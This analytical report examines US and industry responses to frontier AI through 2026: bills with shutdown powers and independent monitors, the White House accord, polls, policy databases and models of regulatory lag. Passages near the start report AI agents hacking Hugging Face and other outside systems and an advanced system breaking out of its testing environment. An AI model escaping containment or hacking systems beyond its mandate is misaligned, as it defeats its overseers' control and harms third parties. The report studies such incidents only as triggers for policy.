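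The treatment of GPT-5.6 is the best available test of whether the government was reacting to capability or to its feud with Anthropic. OpenAI had no comparable feud and still had to limit its launch, so concern about capability extended beyond one company. But the government sent OpenAI a request before launch, whereas it sent Anthropic a legal order three days after launch, and the feud probably explains much of that difference.

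## Incidents, calls to slow down and new bills, July to December 2026

The US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June 2026. Over the next five months, AI systems caused real security incidents, and employees and executives at AI companies asked for slower development. Members of Congress wrote the strictest federal AI bills so far. By 5 December Congress had passed none of them, and the main new safety measures the White House and the developers had adopted were voluntary.

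### From the July hack to the December cryptography warning

Two bills followed within days of the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. One came from Ted Lieu, the congressman who used ChatGPT to write a resolution in 2023. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited the hack.

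The other was the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also introduced on 23 July. Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, said in a statement released by Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*) that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week".

A forecaster using these dates would record a misleading lag of a few days, because Obernolte and Trahan had already released a draft AI bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The hack gave them a vivid argument for legislation they were already writing.

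On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The request was milder than the 2023 pause letter's call for an immediate halt, since it was for the means to slow down later. The signatories also had inside knowledge of the technology and more to lose by criticizing their employers' plans. The letter came five days after the two bills, so it cannot have prompted them.

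In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, the person who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also left. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the period the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

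These events influenced what people asked of Congress. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined other organizations in a letter to the Senate that cited "multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts". The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which had not been prominent in the 2023 debate over extinction. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to check compliance, and states to keep the right to go further.

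The last trigger came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said the public faced no immediate threat. The companies had told the government first, so the National Security Agency had already urged an immediate move to newer standards on 2 December. As with Mythos, the lag should therefore not be measured from the public announcement.

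### What the polls asked

Surveys in the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI, but the questions measured different things.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% of US adults said too fast; 8% said too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were somewhat or very concerned |
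| Transformer, published around the start of December | What they want from the next president | Voters want the president to back an AI slowdown |

The AP-NORC figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which found that majorities in both parties held that view. The Quinnipiac result appears in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That result combines two answers, one of which is "somewhat" concerned, and people who chose it may not want a new law. The poll by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, comes closest to measuring support for a policy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford summarize its result in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

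None of these polls shows that the summer's incidents changed people's minds. Showing that would require asking the same question before and after, and the best earlier figure, Gallup's 80% in October 2025, came from a different question, about safety rules that might slow progress. Concern was already high by then, so it cannot by itself explain why politicians behaved differently a year later. People may have started thinking about AI more often, or giving it more weight when they vote, while their concern stayed much the same, but these polls did not measure either.

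### The White House accord

The Trump administration first considered a regulator run by the industry. By late August officials had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for companies that build the most advanced models, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a body of this kind in finance, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them. A similar body for AI might have had real power over its members, depending on what the order let it enforce.

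On 29 September the heads of AI companies met President Trump, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing". Press accounts, including Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), list the layers as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

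The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but commits no one to them. Basu reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", but David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. ARI and its allies had asked for compulsory audits thirteen days earlier and complained that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

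Four of the six signatories had also made the White House commitments of July 2023. The new promises put more emphasis on outside auditors and company boards. This could make them easier to check, since whether a company has an auditor is a simple factual question. But an audit's usefulness depends on the auditor's access and independence, and there is little room to specify either in one page.

Unlike in 2023, the White House followed up with a deadline. On 3 December its task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". On the day of the accord, Trump had ordered the government to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The deadline does not turn the accord into law, but after the export-control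 directive in June, developers might treat it as more than a suggestion.

### Three bills in Congress

Few of the many proposals in Congress got through even their early stages. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The original FRONTIER Act was then still in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

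By early December, three bills dealt seriously with frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

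| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revised by Trahan; Obernolte not formally a sponsor |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Safety standards | Set by the government | Government approval required | No binding federal standards |
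| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency orders to halt | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

#### Testing

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each have to hire a private verifier licensed by the government and give it unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

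An auditor chosen by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the July bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers were still independent, apparently to address this problem. Putting government staff inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, avoids that conflict of interest, but the government would have to recruit enough people who can test frontier models and keep them when the companies offer higher salaries.

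The July bill would also have closed the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed in California's SB 53. Three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no actual harm, and companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill from the same sponsors.

#### Power to block

The MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases, because a developer would need permission for each one. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Companies might prefer a statute with clear rules to June's requests and sudden orders. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise strong oversight and due process.

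The SAFE AI Act also reaches further by covering models that a company uses only internally. CAISI, the government's testing body, could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a given level of human oversight. These powers would let it prohibit fully automated AI research, which was the subject of the employees' letter and which a rule covering only public releases would miss. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations.

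#### Preemption

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state laws for three years. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators still planned in September to override state laws in exchange for a duty of care on developers and a federal power to block unsafe models. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

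The shift is real but smaller than the comparison suggests. Democrats lead or co-lead all three bills, and they wrote the latest versions around the time their party won both houses of Congress. Obernolte, who had wanted uniform national rules, is not among the sponsors of the revised FRONTIER Act. Dropping preemption may therefore have lost Republican support, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Forecasters should attribute part of the change to the election rather than to greater fear of AI.

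#### Start date

The Commerce Secretary could use the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress moved extraordinarily fast and passed the bill in January 2027, those provisions would not begin until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because a new regulator has to hire staff and write standards before companies can follow them.

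The three proposals will also expire if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. President Trump could veto any that pass.

The MONITOR Act illustrates how much the choice of trigger matters. On 13 September, Schiff (2026) responded to that week's warnings in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supporting independent monitors inside AI companies. He introduced the Act 81 days later. But he wrote that he had heard about the existential threat "for years", so the September warnings may have done more to determine when he acted than what he believed.

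### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. In November, he said he wanted a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

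If each model speeds up work on its successor, an unnoticed flaw in one model could affect the next before anyone has studied the first. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the proposed waiting period between generations would address this danger by slowing the cycle without stopping it.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Safety advocates criticized a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they already were. Amodei's November proposals were considerably stronger, but the text a company gives legislators in private is probably better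 evidence of what it will accept than its chief executive's essays are.

### How six weeks became two or three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait about five times as long.

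Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of restraint than the safeguards of 2025, because the company gave up time in a close race. It is harder to explain as a response to a trigger, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The delay came 20 days after Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, but the company's policy did not require a delay in that case.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is 5 to 7% of the 42 days that Anthropic gave up.

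A simplified calculation, separate from the project's model, shows how most of a delay can disappear. Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability on day $A$ and its fastest rival on day $B$. The world first faces the danger on whichever day comes sooner. If Anthropic alone slips by $d$ days, the danger arrives later by

$$\min(A + d,\ B) - \min(A,\ B)$$

Suppose $d = 42$ and $A = 100$. If the rival would arrive on day 103, the delay moves the danger from day 100 to day 103, a gain of three days. If the rival would arrive on day 98, the gain is zero. Anthropic would have to be at least 42 days ahead for the full delay to count. The gain shrinks further if Anthropic's progress slips by less than 42 days, which is plausible because the smaller-scale research went on. But if the rival also waited 42 days, all 42 days would count in every one of these cases.

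The small estimate therefore supports rules that cover every developer, as Amodei wants, more than it shows that slowing down is pointless. It also measures only timing, and six weeks of security work could prevent a theft or reveal a flaw even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

Other developers made no comparable sacrifice. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". He and Greg Brockman later called for standards to keep people in control of the future, but neither step delayed a model.

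### In force, promised and proposed

The responses differ more in legal status than in ambition.

| Response | Rung on the response ladder | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency's call to upgrade cryptography | Statement | Issued |
| Altman and Brockman's call for standards | Statement | Issued |
| Order for a self-regulatory organization | Executive directive, if signed | Stalled |
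| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Signed, with no legal force |
| SI Force deadline for auditors | Voluntary commitment, with government pressure | Due 31 December |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Voluntary commitment | Under way until January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary commitment | Announced as an experiment |
| Lieu's shutdown bill and the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Binding law, with power to stop a model | Proposed |

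The strength of the government's response rose sharply after July if forecasters count proposals, but fell from its June level if they count only adopted measures. Four bills would give the government power to stop a model, whereas in June it had stopped two models. The count of adopted measures leaves out the voluntary review set up by Trump's June order, which continued.

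## What legislation and policy databases measure

Single-number measures of society's response to AI are usually counts of laws, bills or official documents. The best-known counts rose steeply after ChatGPT's launch and mostly stayed high in 2025, while the US federal government was removing its main rules on frontier AI. These counts reflect fairly well how active legislators and officials were on AI, but they are a poor measure of how much anyone constrained its developers.

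### The main sources

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, has some of the longest data series on AI policy. To count US federal rules, its staff search the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for the phrase "artificial intelligence". For state laws, they search the websites of all 50 states and count a law only if the phrase appears in its final text (Stanford HAI, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, 2025). They have also counted how often legislatures mention AI.

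For national laws, the Index switched in 2026 to data from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital policy worldwide. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) explains how the laws are found and counted. Software searches legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", an AI system analyses the legal texts, and people check the results. Each law counts once, however many AI provisions it contains, and pending bills do not count.

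AGORA, a database from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), holds more than 950 AI governance documents from governments and companies. Its 78 subject tags make it better for finding every document on a topic than for measuring change over time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of national AI policies, including strategies as well as rules. The OECD also publishes an index of how far countries have carried out its AI principles. The index's 28 indicators cover implementation and capacity, not whether the policies work.

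Trackers of US state bills are more detailed. MultiState's list includes AI laws that never use the words "artificial intelligence", and the AI Index added those laws to its own count in 2025. Public Citizen tracks only deepfake laws, and had recorded 36 state laws on intimate images and 20 on elections by the end of 2024. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced in Congress and the states between 2023 and April 2025. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University used this collection to trace wording that legislators had copied from one bill to another. Because of such copying, ten similar bills may reflect far fewer than ten independent reactions to AI.

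### The series and their breaks

The table gives the AI Index's main series. The figures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), the 2025 edition and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A dash means the Index printed no exact figure on that basis.

| Series | First year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislatures, 80 countries (2024 edition) | – | 1,247 | 2,175 | – | – |
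| Legislative sessions that mentioned AI, 75 countries and territories (2025 edition) | – | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| National laws, 116 countries and territories (2025 edition) | 1 (2016) | At least 40 | 30 | 40 | – |
| National laws, G20 countries only (2026 edition) | 0 (2016) | – | – | – | 11 |
| Bills proposed in the US Congress | – | 88 | 181, later revised to 171 | 221 | – |
| US state laws | 1 (2016) | – | 38, later revised to 49 | 131 | 150 |
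| US federal regulations, including executive orders | 1 (2016) | 16 | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 5 (2017) | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |

Combining figures from different editions produces apparent changes that never happened. The 2024 figure of 40 national laws can't be compared with the 2025 figure of 11, which covers only the G20 and comes from a different database. The 2025 edition lists 27 US laws from 2016 to 2024, while the 2026 edition lists 25, although it covers an extra year. Russia's total dropped from 20 to 5 between the same two editions.

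The method for counting mentions of AI also changed. It originally included repeated mentions, but since 2025 it has counted each session at most once. As a result, Britain's total since 2016 fell from 1,490 to 710, even though the second figure covers one more year. The 2026 edition omitted the series.

Stanford HAI seems to have kept its earlier counts of state laws and added a year. The state-by-state totals in the 2026 edition sum to 151 more than those in the 2025 edition, close to the 150 laws reported for 2025. However, the 2026 edition describes a search for the exact phrase alone, without MultiState's additions, so the reported increase from 131 to 150 may be slightly too low.

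The count of federal regulations is the best long series for American policy, because Stanford HAI has used much the same search since 2016. The count of congressional witnesses is also a useful measure of attention. It rose sevenfold in the year after ChatGPT's launch and was still high in 2025, which is further evidence that Congress was still interested in AI when deregulation began. Industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025.

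### Why volume is a poor measure of strength

Most bills fail, so a count of proposed bills mostly measures what politicians want voters to know they care about. Members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024 and passed four, or 1.8%. States passed 38 of the 150 AI bills proposed in 2023, about a quarter.

Many of the laws that do pass have little to do with AI. The 2024 edition rated the 28 national laws of 2023 for relevance and found that two were mainly about AI, 18 had substantial AI provisions, and eight mentioned AI only in passing. Four of that year's 25 federal regulations were highly relevant. One Massachusetts law counts because it sets aside $25 million for AI in a $1.26 billion government technology programme, and a French law counts because it lets a regulator use AI to detect online piracy.

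The same edition divided the more relevant laws into "expansive" ones, which build up a country's AI capabilities, and "restrictive" ones, which limit the use of AI. It classed 17 laws as expansive and 7 as restrictive in 2022, compared with 13 and 8 in 2023. Stanford HAI called this a shift towards restriction, although the number of restrictive laws rose by only one. The total number of laws would be a poor measure of caution, because most of these laws were expansive in both years.

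Even restrictive laws may target harms other than catastrophic risk. Deepfake laws can protect people from serious abuse, but a state with three of them is not obviously more likely to stop a dangerous model than a state with none.

Repeals distort these counts the most, because they usually count as additions. The number of federal AI regulations barely changed, from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025, but the agencies issuing them did. The health department issued the most in 2024, with 14, while the Executive Office of the President issued 28 in 2025. Stanford HAI's list for 2025 includes President Trump's order replacing Biden's, his order against state AI laws, and an export rule on AI chips and model weights that the administration rescinded four months after its publication. Each adds one to a total that readers may take as a measure of how much AI is regulated, though Stanford HAI warns that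 the number of regulations does not show their significance.

### Five measures coded in two ways

Scoring five measures from the record in two ways illustrates the problem. Under the first method, each measure that a database would find scores one point. Under the second, each measure scores the number of its rung on the response ladder. That score is negative if the measure removes another measure on that rung, and zero if it does not address catastrophic risk.

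| Measure | Count | Ladder score |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| Revocation and replacement of that order, January 2025 | 1 | −3 |
| Take It Down Act, a federal law on intimate images, including deepfakes, May 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| Export-control directive against two Anthropic models, June 2026 | 0 | 5 |

The directive gets no point in the count because it was a private letter, which a search of the Federal Register would miss. The totals by year are:

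| Year | Count | Ladder score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3 | −3 + 0 + 4 = 1 |
| 2026 | 0 | 5 |

Measured by count, the response tripled from 2023 to 2025 and then disappeared, but its ladder score fell by two-thirds over the same period and peaked in 2026.

The ladder totals also depend on how far apart the rungs are. If each rung were worth twice the one below (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), the totals would be 4, 4 and 16, and 2025 would equal 2023. The federal part of the 2025 total is negative under either system, since the only positive score that year came from California. A forecaster can therefore be confident that federal policy weakened, but not about whether the country as a whole scored higher or lower in 2025 than in 2023. Neither system accounts for how long a measure lasted. The government lifted the directive after 18 days, while SB 53 is still in force.

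### A study of regulatory lag

A 2026 study on the forum LessWrong tried to measure what drives regulation and how long it takes. The first part covered AI and, for comparison, nuclear energy. It combined a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 with Google search data, as a measure of public interest, and news coverage data from GDELT, a worldwide database of articles.

AI regulatory events rose from an average of 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 per month afterwards. The rise coincided with the most favourable sustained period of news coverage of AI. The study suggests that regulators may respond to a technology's prominence and strategic importance as well as to signs of danger, which fits much of the record from 2023.

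The study then tested whether one series helped to predict another. Search interest predicted more favourable coverage (p = 0.006), but favourable coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905). A p-value of 0.006 means that if the two were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about six times in a thousand. Media and public attention were correlated, with coefficients of 0.538 to 0.641. Once the analysis included searches, the volume of news did not improve predictions of regulation.

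These results suggest that journalists followed the public more than they led it. The tests of whether public attention predicts regulatory events were inconclusive. Attention, coverage and regulation all jumped at about the same time, so the data contain essentially one large change to learn from. A high p-value also doesn't prove that coverage had no effect on the public.

The rise in events depends on who compiled the list and how. If the data cover every month of the eleven years, the two rates imply only about 14 events before the launch and 37 after it. Someone coding events by hand in 2026 will find a well-known rule from 2023 more easily than an obscure one from 2016. If the list missed half of the early events, the true increase would be 3.3-fold rather than 6.7-fold. The AI Index's count of national laws fell from at least 40 in 2022 to 30 in 2023. Both series can be accurate, since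 an event need not be a law and laws take longer to pass, but a forecaster would draw opposite conclusions from them about the first year after ChatGPT.

#### From capability to binding rule

The second part of the study measured lags for six advances, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, self-driving vehicles and the protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2, in China, the EU, Britain and the United States. For each it looked for three dates: when the capability was announced ($T_0$), when a government first formally recognized it ($T_1$) and when the first binding rule took effect ($T_2$). Then

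$$\text{recognition lag} = T_1 - T_0, \qquad \text{response lag} = T_2 - T_1$$

and the total lag is the sum of the two. A negative recognition lag means that a government had a relevant policy document before the capability existed. For ChatGPT in the EU, the study takes the first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, as recognition. The recognition lag is −19 months and the response lag 51 months, for a total of 32.

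Separating the recognition lag from the response lag shows that governments often notice a capability quickly and then take years to make a binding rule. In the EU example, both lags depend heavily on the choice of $T_1$, because the 2021 draft had no clear place for a model like ChatGPT. If recognition came with the Council's text of December 2022, the recognition lag would be about zero and the response lag 32 months.

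China was fastest on every advance for which it had a rule, taking 8.5 months for ChatGPT, 5.0 for GPT-4 and 9.5 for self-driving vehicles. The United States took 24 months for self-driving vehicles. No government had a binding rule on AI tools like AlphaFold 2 by the end of 2025. The study could not calculate a median time for Britain or the United States because too many of their cases still had no binding rule when the data ended. SB 53 took effect just after that, in January 2026.

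The study has several weak points.

- It gives China's median total lag as 10.2 months in one place and 31 in another. The second figure comes from an analysis with "collapsed" milestones, which probably means that it merged related advances such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The EU's figure also changes, from at least 32 months to at least 62. With so few cases, merging two of them could triple the median.
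- It says that China proposed its rules on generative AI about 170 days after ChatGPT's launch. The regulator published the draft on 11 April 2023, which is 132 days. The study's figures for Italy's order (120 days), China's final measures (258), Biden's order (334) and the agreement on the EU AI Act (373) do match the official dates.
- It counts one rule as a response to several advances. China's lag is 3.5 months shorter for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT only because GPT-4 came out 3.5 months later and the same measures ended both lags. The study acknowledges this problem for the EU.
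- It treats any binding rule as the end of a lag, whatever the rule is for. China's 8.5 months is the time it took to regulate mainly what chatbots write.

The study also concludes that AI adoption by American businesses grew about 3.5 times as fast as regulation. That figure is an 8.4-fold rise in the share of businesses using AI divided by a 2.4-fold rise in federal regulations, from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024. The two rises are not comparable, because the regulation figures count only the rules added each year, while the adoption figures count every business using AI, including those that adopted it in earlier years.

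The lags for individual cases are worth using once a forecaster has checked the dates, but the medians are too unstable to put into a model.

### Scoring policies with language models

Reading every document would solve much of the problem with counts but takes too long, so researchers have begun to automate the reading. Carvão and colleagues built a tool that scores a policy on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each subject has a rubric of weighted items, 31 in all. In the safety rubric, for example, testing requirements have a weight of 25% and whistleblower protections 10%.

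The tool splits a policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converts each passage and each rubric item into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The score of policy $p$ on item $v$ is that of its best-matching passage:

$$s(p, v) = \max_i \frac{c_i \cdot v}{|c_i|\,|v|}$$

Here $c_i$ is the embedding of passage $i$, and the fraction measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Taking the best match keeps the rest of a long bill from diluting a short but important clause, but a single passing reference can then raise the score too much.

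The researchers developed the tool on 91 policies and interviewed 24 experts about its design. They then ran it on 883 documents from AGORA, spot-checked its classifications against AGORA's tags (29 of which correspond to one of the five subjects), and compared its scores with those of six commercial language models. These checks are reasonable evidence that the tool recognizes subjects, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistakes.

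The tool also has trouble separating related subjects. The 20 policies chosen as examples of safety and security averaged 53.3 out of 100 on that subject and 54.7 on national security. The researchers regard the overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since protecting a power grid from hackers, for example, serves both purposes. That is plausible, but the overlap makes the scores hard to use for tracking only one of the two.

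The tool measures whether a document covers a topic, not the document's legal force, which is the larger limitation for a response function. It does not distinguish a clause that requires safety tests from one that exempts companies from them. An order that repealed a reporting duty could therefore score as high on safety as the order that created the duty. One of the experts suggested adding an enforcement item to every rubric, which would bring the scores closer to the response ladder.

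*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for models, built from 1,233 laws, rules and proposals. For each one, a model must predict whether it passes, which of 34 kinds of organization or group it affects, and whether it helps or harms them.

The checks on accuracy are stricter too. People labelled 679 cases from cited evidence, and only these serve as test cases. A separate language model labelled another 4,235, which the researchers use for training. Models are trained on policies from before 2024 and tested on later ones. This reduces the risk that a model has already been trained on the answers, but a commercial model's original training data may still include what happened to a policy.

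Le and colleagues also score predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on policies that passed and the accuracy on policies that failed. By the AI Index's figures, a program that predicted failure for all 221 AI bills in Congress in 2024 would be right 98% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss.

A model fine-tuned on the collected evidence predicted effects on the parties better than several AI agents playing the parties' roles. The predicted direction of those effects is more useful than a topic score for estimating a response function, because a rule that constrains developers and a repeal that frees them should have opposite signs. But a score based only on direction would be the same for a reporting requirement and a ban on release, so a forecaster would still have to read each measure to judge its strength.

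## Fitting a response function to four years of evidence

The record since November 2022 rules out some simple response functions but is too short to estimate a good one. The American federal government's response surged in 2023, retreated in 2025 and surged again in 2026. A rigid model fails to match at least one of these episodes, and fitting a more flexible model to all three leaves no episodes to test it on.

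### Three models on two dates

In the capability model, regulation gets steadily stricter as AI systems improve. In the surge model, ChatGPT sets off one burst of regulation that then fades. In the attention model, the response equals the attention AI receives multiplied by how receptive those in power are.

Nobody seems to have published these models as numerical forecasts, although Barnett's 2023 essay came close to the capability model. The table therefore shows what each model implied for federal rules on frontier AI. The surge model uses the 12-month decay time from the earlier example.

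| Model | Implied in November 2023 | Result by December 2025 | Implied in December 2025 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Stricter rules by the end of 2025 | Wrong: Trump revoked the main order | Stricter rules in 2026 | Right |
| Surge | 12% of the 2023 response left by December 2025 | Right about the direction | 8% left by June 2026 | Wrong: the government took two models offline |
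| Attention | Depends on the 2024 election | Right, given the winner | Weak response under the same president | Wrong, unless receptivity varies by type of threat |

The capability model would have predicted the wrong direction for US federal policy in 2025, but it did better elsewhere. EU duties on general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and California enacted SB 53 a month later. Barnett's own forecast runs to 2035, so one bad year cannot refute it.

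The surge model looked best in December 2025, when Radical Blog, published by an investment firm, wrote that the administration had adopted "an entirely hands-off stance" on AI regulation. Six months later, the same administration stopped a release. A defender of the model could add Mythos as a second trigger, but it still wouldn't predict when the next trigger will come or how large it will be.

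The attention model can fit the evidence from 2026 if receptivity was much higher for threats to national security, but forecasters had little reason to estimate the size of that difference before Mythos.

A small calculation shows how little the good fit proves. Score the strongest new federal safety measure of each episode by its rung on the response ladder, which gives 3 for 2023, 0 for 2025 and 5 for 2026. Set attention to 10 each time, so that

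$$R = k \times 10 \times P$$

If Biden's receptivity is set to 1, then $k$ is 0.3, and Trump's receptivity is 0 in 2025 and 5/3 for security threats in 2026. The fit is perfect, but three adjustable numbers can match any three results. If the government had ignored Mythos, a receptivity of 0 would have fitted equally well. Attention also varied between episodes, and estimating it would add more adjustable numbers.

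### How long a response takes

President Biden signed his order 334 days after ChatGPT's launch, and President Trump signed his 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The average lag is 195 days. Suppose that a government which has not yet responded is equally likely to do so on any given day, so that lags follow an exponential distribution. The 95% interval for the average lag then runs from

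$$\frac{2 \times 390}{11.14} \approx 70 \text{ days} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{2 \times 390}{0.484} \approx 1{,}610 \text{ days}$$

Here 390 is the sum of the two lags, and the divisors come from the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The upper limit is about 4.4 years. If the next lag comes from the same distribution as these two, whatever that distribution is, it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between them.

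Choosing the episodes afterwards makes the estimate too short. ChatGPT and Mythos are in the sample because an order followed, while o1, o3 and GPT-5 led to no known federal order. Suppose a forecaster counts the days from each of those launches to 7 April 2026, after which any new order would probably have been a response to Mythos. These are censored observations of 572, 356 and 243 days, and they raise the estimated average to

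$$\frac{390 + 572 + 356 + 243}{2} \approx 780 \text{ days}$$

That is four times the first estimate. It is not reliable either, because the three waiting periods overlap, but the difference shows how much the answer depends on which launches count as triggers.

### How often governments act

The hand-coded list of regulatory events in the lag study implies about 37 events in the 37 months from December 2022 to December 2025. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the rate is 0.70 to 1.38 events a month, which looks fairly precise.

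The estimate is less precise than it looks because governments copy one another. New York softened its frontier AI law to resemble California's, and several governments restricted DeepSeek's app within weeks of each other. If the 37 events were really eight independent clusters, a number chosen only for illustration, the estimate would fall to between 0.09 and 0.43 clusters a month. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, compared with about twice when all 37 events are treated as independent.

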